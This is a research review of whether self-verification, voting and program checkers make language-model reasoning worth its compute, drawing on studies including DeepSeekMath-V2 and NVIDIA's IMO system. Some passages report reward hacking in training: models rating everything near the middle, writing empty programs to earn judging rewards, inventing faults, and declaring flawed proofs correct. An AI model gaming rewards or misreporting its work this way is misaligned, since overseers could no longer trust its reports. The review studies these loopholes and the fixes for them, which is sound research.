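| Model | One check | Vote among seven checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1 | 31.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned | 69.4 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 63.4 | 38.1 |
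| Phi-4-Reasoning, fine-tuned | 61.0 | 33.3 |

Voting clearly helped only the fine-tuned Qwen model, raising its success at finding the first wrong step from 44.9 to 81.7 percent. The original GPT-OSS model rejected 76 percent of the valid but unusual solutions with one check and 81 percent with voting. The fine-tuned Phi model already accepted too many solutions, and with voting it accepted all of them, including the faulty ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting removes a model's occasional mistakes but reinforces those it makes consistently.

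Voting alone probably doesn't explain some of the drops, such as the fall from 54 to 31 percent. The single checks always used the model's most likely next token, while the seven checks sampled tokens with some randomness. The majority of those seven should still usually agree with the single check. Each result also comes from only one run.

### One check on many answers or five on few

When the number of checks is fixed, checking one answer repeatedly leaves others unchecked. In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) first studied the value of repeated checks with simulated verdicts. They generated five verdicts for each of 512 items with known labels, flipping the correct verdict at a chosen rate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong items.

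- When 35 percent of all verdicts were wrong, a majority of five raised balanced accuracy from 65.8 to 77.4 percent.
- When the main error was accepting 45 percent of wrong items, it rose only from 77.0 to 79.2 percent.
- When 65 percent of all verdicts were wrong, it fell from 35.9 to 23.6 percent.

These results closely match what probability theory predicts for independent errors. A majority vote of five changes an error rate of 35 percent to about 24 percent, 45 percent to about 41 percent, and 65 percent to about 76 percent.

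The gain also shrank as more of the errors were shared. In another simulation with a 35 percent error rate, five independent verdicts gained 11.0 points over one. The gain fell to 6.0 points when the other four verdicts were copies of the first on about half of the items, and to zero when they were copies on every item.

Hu and colleagues then divided 5,120 checks in two ways. One check on each of 5,120 items gave a balanced accuracy of 60.5 percent, and five checks on each of 1,024 items gave 63.8 percent. A policy that stopped checking an item when another check seemed unlikely to add information reached 65.4 percent on 1,497 items, with an average of 3.4 checks per item.

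With the same compute, checking each item five times gave better verdicts but covered only a fifth as many items. If each item needs its own verdict, single checks produce roughly 3,100 correct verdicts and groups of five only about 650. For training, however, reliable verdicts on fewer items were apparently more useful. When Hu and colleagues used the verdicts as rewards to train another model, it scored 61.5 percent with five checks per item and 58.3 percent with one.

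### How far checkers share their errors

Using different models seems likely to help avoid shared errors. In another test, Hu and colleagues found that five checks by the same checker raised balanced accuracy only from 71.9 to 72.2 percent, while checks by five different checkers raised it to 80.2 percent. They also found errors overlapped by 78 percent for repeated checks by one model, 54 percent for models from the same family and 32 percent for models from different families.

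These overlap figures need caution because Hu and colleagues do not name the models, and some of their other statistics do not fit together. For checkers from different families, they report disagreement on 43 percent of verdicts but also an agreement score (kappa) of 0.74. If both numbers describe the same pairs of checkers, at least one is wrong, because kappa cannot exceed the share of verdicts on which the checkers agree, which here would be 57 percent.

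Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much less benefit from mixing families. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of models' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, and averaged the results. With an average correlation of φ, a panel of k models is worth about

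k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.389, slightly below the 0.44 for models from the same family. Asking the models to reason before answering increased the average correlation to 0.456.

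On this dataset the panel was about as accurate as its best member (72.0 versus 71.8 percent). On two similar datasets it was less accurate than the best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying that member requires already knowing the answers. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed. It was worth 2.0 votes in a test with definite answers, where the models chose the better of two responses.

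*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for labeling online shopping data, where 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members, which shows that even two or three independent votes can be useful.

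This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that models check solutions from other model families better than their own. A checker can avoid the solver's mistakes and still make the same mistakes as the other checkers.

Shared errors may become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models both answered a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to have chosen the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed.

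Attempts to combine verdicts better have had mixed results. Kohli tried weighting the models by their accuracy and estimating their typical errors, but the reliable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters. In Iyengar's data, a combined score from many weak verifiers picked a correct solution on 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 percent for the models' verdicts. On GPQA, the same score reached only about 43 percent, less than a single check.

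### Too little compute or the same mistake

Extra layers can fail to help because no reliable check fits the budget. A checker that cannot do the necessary work may accept right and wrong answers equally often. If it accepts half of each, three independent layers leave 12 or 13 of the 100 answers, and 60 percent of those are right, the same as with no check. Dividing a fixed budget among more layers can cause this failure, because each check may then be too short to finish.

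Extra layers of checking can also fail when every checker has enough compute but makes the same mistake. On the equation task, one check by GPT-OSS judged 98 percent of the ordinary solutions correctly but only 54 percent of the unusual ones, although the algebra was barely harder. After training on solutions with written explanations, Phi-4-Reasoning judged 96.8 percent of the unusual solutions correctly with a single check. The original model therefore lacked the right method for judging them, and more checks of the same kind could not fix that.

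The two causes are harder to tell apart on difficult problems. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. If the models had erred independently at the same average rate, that would have happened with only about 15 percent. The models may have been misled by the same plausible mistake, or they may have lacked the compute to follow the arguments they accepted. A longer check could help if they lacked compute. If they were misled by the same mistake, a longer check might repeat it, and a checker with different training would be a better choice.

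The claim that extra layers of checking have the same limit as the solver applies only when no adequate check fits the budget. Otherwise, the value of another layer depends on how often it catches errors that the earlier layers missed, which can be measured. Iyengar measured this on half the problems, using 32 solutions to each and the known answers, and used the results to choose how many checks to run on the other half. His choices came within 0.1 points of the best possible division of the budget on both MATH-500 and GPQA.

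## Can training and a larger budget make self-checking pay?

Most of the experiments so far used models without special training as checkers. Singhi and colleagues found that training a verifier can cut the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16. Training may also help a model solve problems, or solve them in fewer tokens, which leaves more of the budget for other attempts or checks.

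### Training a model to judge instead of solve

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train three sizes of Qwen2.5 in two ways. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for each prompt, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. In the first version, the model solved mathematics problems and earned a reward when its answer matched the known one. In the second, it saw a problem and one of its own answers to it, and earned a reward only for correctly judging whether that answer was right.

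Half of the answers to be judged were right and half were wrong, so a model could not do well by approving everything. Both versions ran for 1,000 steps on the same collection of problems, with 128 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Trained to solve: accuracy | Tokens per answer | Trained to judge: accuracy | Tokens per answer |
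|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Accuracy was about the same, so the main gain was in using fewer tokens. After training as a judge, the largest model could write nearly four answers with the tokens it needed for one after training as a solver. The shorter reasoning may reduce accuracy on the hardest problems, though. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored higher on MATH-500 (74.7 versus 70.9 percent) but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7 versus 18.1 percent).

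Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to the model's ability to notice its own errors while solving a problem. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the one trained to solve.

Training to judge also made the smallest model a much better checker. Its accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6 to 62.3 percent, while training to solve barely changed it, to 46.0 percent. For the largest model, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result, 69.5 and 68.8 percent, up from 64.5.

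Checking answers in a separate step after solving helped less. Chen and colleagues trained the smallest model as a judge, had it check its own answers, and combined the verdicts with a majority vote. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500, 1.4 points on a set of olympiad problems, and about one problem in 30 on AIME 2025, but it added nothing on a fourth benchmark. The plain vote used less compute, because it had the same number of answers and no checks. Adding more votes might not have closed the gap, though, because the plain vote scored only 55.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 54.6 percent for an average single answer.

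Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best results. With the same 1,000 total steps, average accuracy rose to 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 percent for the three sizes, 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than with training only to solve.

Training a judge takes more compute than training a solver for the same number of steps. At each step, the model writes 1,024 answers and then 1,024 verdicts on a selection of them, whereas training a solver takes only the answers. Over 1,000 steps, that is about a million extra verdicts. If each verdict took 1,000 tokens, they would add a billion tokens to training. The 7-billion-parameter model saves about 3,300 tokens per answer, so it would make up for the extra training tokens after roughly 300,000 answers. A widely used model would reach that number quickly, but a model trained for one small project might not.

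### Solving and comparing in the same training run

Singh and colleagues, whose tournament picks a solution by comparing pairs, also trained a model on writing and checking solutions at the same time. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write several programs for each of 24,000 coding problems and ran tests to find out which were correct. The model then rated its own programs in pairs. They converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and rewarded the model for it only if it was within 0.2 of the true value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a faulty one.

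For example, ratings of 0.9 for a correct program and 0.1 for a faulty one earn (0.9 + (1 − 0.1)) / 2 = 0.9. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.5 earn only 0.45, because the second rating is too far from 0 to count. Without this cutoff, the model learned to rate everything near the middle, which avoided large errors but made the ratings useless.

Joint training had another loophole. If both programs in a pair could be faulty, the model could write empty programs, rate them as faulty and collect the reward for judging. Singh and colleagues therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program.

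To keep the amount of training equal, both versions produced eight outputs per problem in training. The ordinary version used all eight to write programs, while the joint version used four to write programs and four to compare them. The joint version's single-attempt accuracy was still 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests. Training the ordinary version for longer with fewer outputs per problem did not help it catch up.

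The joint version also stayed ahead when both models used the tournament to pick a program. With 16 programs and 32 comparisons, learning to compare pairs beat learning to rate programs one at a time by 6.5 to 7.3 points on the three benchmarks.

This is good evidence that some of a training budget should go to checking, although the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of task. When the compute budget at the time of use is fixed, the single-attempt gains matter most because they require no separate check.

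### Stopping early to pay for the check

A system can also save tokens on the first attempt and spend them on a check. In Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, the solver is a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the verifier began as a copy of it. The system works in three stages:

1. The solver starts writing. Whenever it writes a word of hesitation such as "hmm", the system pauses it and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question of whether the solution is complete. If "Yes" is more likely, the solver stops.
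2. The verifier makes several fast checks, which skip the written reasoning. If enough of them agree, the system accepts their verdict. Otherwise the verifier makes a slow check, or several if there were many fast ones.
3. If the verifier finds an error, the solver gets the feedback and writes one new solution. The system returns it without another check.

Zhong and colleagues trained the verifier on only 1,526 examples. They rewarded it for locating the first error in a piece of reasoning, or for correctly reporting that there was none, and reduced the reward if its response was too long or too short.

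With eight fast checks, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 56.6 to 73.3 percent, or from 17 to 22 of the 30 problems, while output tokens fell by 4 percent. On AIME 2025, the system solved 15 problems instead of 13. On CNMO, a Chinese olympiad benchmark, early stopping alone cut tokens by 57 percent but lowered accuracy from 55.5 to 44.4 percent. Adding the verifier brought accuracy back to 55.5 percent, with 20 percent fewer tokens than the solver alone used.

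This count leaves out the tokens the verifier reads, so the gain at a fixed budget is less clear than it looks. On AIME 2024, the first solutions took about two-thirds as many tokens as the solver's normal output. If reading a token takes as much compute as writing one, reading those solutions once would raise the total to about 1.6 times the original budget, and reading them again for each of the eight checks would raise it to about six times. The system can avoid most of that increase by storing the computation from the first reading and reusing it, since all eight checks start from the same text.

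The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, the system scores 67.5 percent on AIME 2024 with one solution, not 73.3. With 16 solutions, it reaches about 83 percent. In the published version, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report 83.3 percent, with fewer tokens than the methods they compared it with. Their verifier was also better at finding errors than an existing 32-billion-parameter verifier, and used about 2.3 times less compute. The solver had no extra training, so the gains are in checking and compute use.

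### Proofs have no vote to beat

Checking is more likely to be worth the compute on mathematical proofs, because a system cannot choose among them by majority vote. A system that writes a thousand proofs but cannot judge them can only pick one at random, which is no better than writing a single proof. The main alternative to checking is therefore one longer attempt.

Developers test these systems on contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems worth seven points each. A 2025 verify-and-refine pipeline prompted a model, without extra training, to write a proof, look for errors and revise it. It solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems whether the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. When the same models instead wrote 32 solutions and submitted the best one, they scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 percent respectively.

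Thirty-two attempts is a fairly strong baseline, and the gap is large. But a proof that goes through many rounds of checks and revisions can easily use more tokens than 32 attempts, so the scores don't show which method is better at equal compute.

### How DeepSeek trained a solver to admit its errors

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The researchers started with 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

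The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and scores the proof. If its response has the required form, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the experts' score. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 receives a reward of 0.5.

This reward does not stop the verifier from giving a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that do not exist. Such a critique would be useless for revision, because the solver would try to repair steps that were already correct. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to judge whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. It gives the critique a mark between 0 and 1. They multiply the first verifier's reward by this mark, so a correct score with invented faults receives little or no reward.

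With this addition, the average mark for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The true improvement may be smaller, because the second verifier gave those marks and the first was trained to get high marks from it.

The solver came next, with the verifier's score for each proof as its reward. Shao and colleagues noticed that it usually declared its own proofs correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

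reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the solver's own score is to the verifier's and on the second verifier's mark. The table shows some possible rewards when that mark is 1:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
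| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model gets more reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for claiming that the failed proof is correct, but it gets far more for a good proof than for either. Its best strategy is to find and fix the faults before finishing.

As the solver improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran many checks on each new proof and had the second verifier review every complaint. If it confirmed enough of the harshest critiques, the proof got the score given in those critiques. If it confirmed no complaints, the proof got a 1. This procedure replaced the human experts entirely in the last two rounds of training.

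### Sixty-four checks for every proof

In the final search, one model both writes and checks the proofs. The search starts with 64 proofs, and the model checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks. The search then keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight critiques of it, preferring those that report faults. The model writes one revised proof from each pair, so a round produces 512 new proofs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

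If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, a single round takes over 33,000 model calls, nearly all of them for checking. Mathematicians graded the resulting proofs:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 (China's national olympiad) | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human participant got 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs, a large improvement over the small models that approved nearly all of their own answers.

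Shao and colleagues tested revision on a smaller scale, using 31 problems proposed for IMO 2024. The model revised each proof until it was satisfied or reached a limit on attempts, and the average proof improved as that limit rose from one to eight. The proof that the model rated best of 32 was also clearly better than the average one. The researchers did not test how the model would do with the same compute and no checking.

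The second result shows that the model's self-assessments contain useful information. But the first does not show that revision is the best use of the tokens, because the single attempt had a smaller budget. Each attempt was limited to about 128,000 tokens, and hard problems often needed more, so part of the gain probably came from having more tokens to finish, as in Dip and colleagues' experiments with SEVRA. DeepSeek also scored these results with its own verifier, which the solver had been trained to score well on.

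Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia uses a similar loop, in which a verifier sends proofs with small faults to a reviser and proofs with a critical flaw back to the solver for a new start (Google DeepMind, 2026). Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report that Aletheia scored 95.1 percent, as graded by human experts, on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 olympiad-level problems. The underlying model, Gemini Deep Think, had reached up to 90 percent as its compute grew. These two scores alone don't separate the effect of the loop from that of a larger budget.

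### One objection is enough

DeepSeek's search accepts a proof only if all 64 checks approve it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of rule separately and found that it worked much better than a majority vote among checks, which hardly improved on a single check.

Checks can easily miss a subtle error, so a majority vote may let a faulty proof through. Suppose each check finds the error in a faulty proof 30 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a correct proof 3 percent of the time. With five independent checks, a majority would reject the faulty proof only 16 percent of the time. If one objection is enough to reject a proof, the system rejects the faulty proof 83 percent of the time and a correct one 14 percent of the time. Rejecting on one objection works as long as false objections are rare.

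Repeating the same check wastes compute if the verifier overlooks the same passage each time. Huang and colleagues therefore developed a progressive version, in which the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. This catches obvious mistakes in one check and examines the remaining proofs more closely.

In a set of 1,000 human-graded proofs, GPT-5-mini rejected about 66 percent of the faulty proofs with a single check and 82 percent with up to seven. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92 to 85 percent. A correct proof was therefore about 4.6 times as likely to be accepted as a faulty one, up from about 2.7 times with a single check.

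Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had marked as correct. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of them and a minor one in another nine, so some of its apparent mistakes were not mistakes. The much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B had reported a nonexistent error in 18 of its 20 cases, so the rule is risky with a weak checker.

They then used Gemini 3 Pro to solve the IMO 2025 problems with and without checks. The token counts include input tokens, at one-sixth of the weight of output tokens:

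| Method | Points out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revision, with 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revision, with progressive checks | 22 | 985,000 |

Progressive checks worked better than repeated whole-proof checks and used 25 percent fewer tokens. The comparison with the direct answer is less informative, because that method had only about an eighth of the tokens. The experiment did not include a direct attempt with 985,000 tokens. Most of the nine-point gain came from one problem, where the score rose from 0 to 7.

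### What the compute bought at IMO 2026

NVIDIA published an unusually detailed account of its costs in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Its system scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one above the gold-medal threshold. The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. One was the public version. NVIDIA trained the second on examples of proofs and checks, and the third by reinforcement learning. The rewards for the third were like DeepSeek's, but without the one for honest self-assessment.

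The system starts with 384 proofs per problem. The two specially trained versions each check every proof eight times, and a proof passes only if all 16 verdicts are perfect. If none passes, the system revises the best proofs and checks again, for up to eight rounds. Finding the six submitted proofs took 707 million tokens. Because the system finished the rounds it had started, the whole run took 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 hours of GPU time, or 800 hours per problem.

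Most of the contest score came from proofs that no model had revised. The system earned full marks on four problems, and on three of them the checks had picked the successful proof out of the first batch. The proofs for the two hardest problems earned one point each, although the verifiers had rated them higher. After the deadline, the search continued for another 890 hours of GPU time and found a better proof for one of these two problems. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave it four points.

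A development set of 30 problems, worth 210 points in total, allows a rough estimate of what revision adds. Three other language models graded the proofs. The version trained by reinforcement learning earned 135 points with 128 first-round attempts per problem and 139 with 256. If each further doubling also added four points, it would earn about 147 with 1,024 attempts.

When the same version could instead revise its proofs over eight rounds, with at most 1,024 attempts in total, it scored 180 points. So revision probably did much better than fresh attempts would have. The comparison is not at equal compute, because the model checked each proof up to 64 times in the revision run and eight times in the first-round test. The two runs also used different prompts.

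Moshkov and colleagues did make one comparison with nearly equal numbers of tokens for writing proofs. Doubling the attempts from 128 to 256 added four points, while including 64 attempts by the other specially trained version added 24 points. The second version solved problems that the first could not, so using a different solver helped far more than giving the same one extra attempts.

They also measured how much their training had improved the verifiers, using 300 proofs from the development set. In the table, a proof passes only if every verdict is perfect, except in the last row:

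| Checkers | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version, 8 checks | 77.2% | 31.6% | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement-learning version, 8 checks | 35.8% | 12.4% | 2.9 |
| Version trained on examples, 8 checks | 30.9% | 4.5% | 6.9 |
| Both trained versions, 16 checks | 18.7% | 1.1% | 17 |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 approve | 40.6% | 17.0% | 2.4 |

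Training made the verifiers much stricter, and the two trained versions caught each other's errors. The ratio of 17 is uncertain because it rests on only two wrong proofs that passed. One had a minor gap. The other was worthless, but all three versions gave it perfect scores in all eight of their checks, so extra checks of this kind were unlikely to catch it, however many were run.

The strict rule also rejects four out of five correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues accept this because a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool for revision or later submission, while a wrongly accepted one ends the search. That makes sense when the aim is to solve as many problems as possible and compute is plentiful. With a small budget, a system may run out of compute before any correct proof passes.

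Training takes compute in addition to what the searches use. In about 70 percent of the 414,890 training examples, the model learned to check proofs or to check other checks. That stage ran on 512 GPUs, and reinforcement learning used another setup with 1,088. Anyone can now download the trained models, so later users don't have to repeat the training, but they still need compute for every search.

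## What changes when a program does the checking?

A language model that checks another's work can accept the same plausible mistake, but an ordinary program can check some answers instead. A test suite runs software on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. A constraint checker checks an answer against a list of rules, such as "no two neighboring countries may have the same color". A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones.

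The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura stresses that users have to trust only a small part of the software, the kernel, and that other programs can check the same proofs independently. Even the kernel can have bugs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. But such a bug is unrelated to a solver's misreading of a problem, so the kernel and the solver are unlikely to err in the same place by accident.

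Running a program also usually takes little compute. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 8 trillion operations to write a 500-token answer. A test suite that keeps one processor core busy for ten seconds uses tens of billions, about 1 percent as many. λ in the cost formula is then close to zero, and N checked attempts take hardly more compute than N unchecked ones. If the program also makes no mistakes, accuracy equals coverage.

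### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of checking using GPT-4, one of the strongest models of its time. They gave it 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- Game of 24: make 24 from four numbers.
- Graph coloring: color the points of a small network with a given number of colors, so that no two linked points match.
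- Blocksworld: plan a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same planning task, with its terms disguised by unrelated words such as "succumb" and "pain".

In the self-critique version, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate prompt. If it rejected the solution, the next prompt contained its critique and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions a program did the judging. It told GPT-4 about every error, about the first error, or only that the answer was wrong. Stechly and colleagues also tried giving no feedback at all, so that GPT-4 answered the original prompt afresh until a solution passed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

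| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges and criticizes | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Vote among 15 attempts | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Program lists every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, program checks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
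| Up to 25 fresh attempts, program checks | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-critique hurt results most on graph coloring, where GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. It accepted 4 percent of the correct colorings and 7 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, a sign that a coloring was wrong. Checking a coloring is very easy, since it only requires comparing the two colors at the ends of each link, but GPT-4's critiques mentioned links that did not exist. On networks this small, that error was avoidable and did not come from a lack of compute.

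Blocksworld was the exception. GPT-4 accepted about 85 percent of the right plans and 19 percent of the wrong ones, and self-critique raised its score by 15 points. Those rates imply that 82 percent of its verdicts were correct, but Stechly and colleagues report 72 percent, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. GPT-4 still scored higher when the program did the checking, whichever kind of feedback it received.

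On three of the four tasks, telling the model only that its answer was wrong helped about as much as detailed feedback. In the Game of 24, it raised the score by 31 points, compared with 33 when the program also gave the value of the failed expression. On graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, it did slightly better than detailed feedback. The detail clearly mattered only in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score by 47 points, compared with 20 for saying only that the answer was wrong.

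Fresh attempts also use much less compute than rounds of feedback. In a run that goes the full 15 rounds, the last prompt contains 14 earlier attempts, and over the whole run the model reads earlier attempts 105 times and writes 15 new ones. If reading an attempt takes as much compute as writing one and the system stores nothing between rounds, the run uses as much compute as 120 fresh attempts. With 25 fresh attempts, GPT-4 beat every feedback method except in Blocksworld.

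These scores avoid the flaw of the self-correction experiments that stopped as soon as an answer matched the known one. A program can check colors or moves without a known solution, so it works just as well on a new problem.

GPT-4 is out of date, however, and its error rates are a weak guide to how reasoning models perform. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost always right on Tomlinson and colleagues' formal tasks, so a check would have little to fix. The reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Neither study repeated the comparison with a program, so it is unclear how much of the program's lead would remain on harder versions of these puzzles.

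### More attempts under a reliable check

With 15 attempts at each coloring problem, GPT-4 solved 40 percent of them. It would have solved 93 percent if every attempt at every problem had a 16 percent chance of success. The actual share was lower because problems differ in difficulty. GPT-4 solves the easy ones in the first few attempts and may need hundreds for the rest.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a curve of the form

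c = exp(a × k^b),

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems from GitHub, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system of the time solved 43 percent in one attempt. A curve through DeepSeek's two results has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27 percent for five attempts, close to the 29.6 percent that they measured, and 65 percent for 1,000. Quadrupling the attempts from 250 would thus add only about nine points, but voting on mathematics problems had stopped improving long before that.

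A reliable check can make a weaker model better value. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek cost $10.80 for the whole set. One attempt per problem cost $39 with GPT-4o, which solved 24.0 percent, and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7 percent. The weaker model is not always the better choice, though. At an equal number of operations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion version on problems requiring Lean proofs, but the larger model was nearly always ahead on competitive programming.

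### Writing down what counts as right

Human developers wrote the tests that come with SWE-bench Lite. For a new bug, someone has to write tests first or have a model write them. If the model fixing the bug also writes the tests, it may build any misreading of the problem into them, and its incorrect fix will then pass.

Tests are also imperfect. Wrong programs that pass limit what resampling can achieve, and correct programs that fail waste attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results for the same program from run to run. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had tests that failed a solution listed as correct, for example because several outputs were valid and the tests allowed only one.

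A proof checker has no such gaps, but it checks proofs only of the statement someone typed in. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made a theorem easier to prove than intended would go unnoticed.

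An expert can spot the slip in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library just to define its terms. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. As of November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

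The proof has to be in Lean as well. If the solver writes in Lean, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments, each attempt is ready to check. If it writes an ordinary proof first, somebody has to translate it, and the translation can be far longer than the original. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. At ten tokens a line, writing it out once would take 130 million tokens. Running the check also took a lot of computing power. According to Xena, it ran out of memory and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

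Most papers are much smaller than that, and models now do much of the translating. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can verify their own results. This saves human labor but uses tokens, which should be counted in the compute budget.

### Deciding which candidates to check

When a check takes a lot of compute, a system can use a score that takes little compute to decide which candidates to check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) shows how to do this with the least expected compute.

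Suppose it takes 1 unit of compute to write and score a candidate answer, and 10 units to check one. A fifth of the candidates score high, and half of those are right. Of the rest, 5 percent are right. Checking every candidate brings the total to 11 units per candidate, and 14 percent pass, so each correct answer takes about 79 units on average. Checking only the high scorers brings the average total to 3 units per candidate, and 10 percent of all candidates pass, so each correct answer takes 30 units on average.

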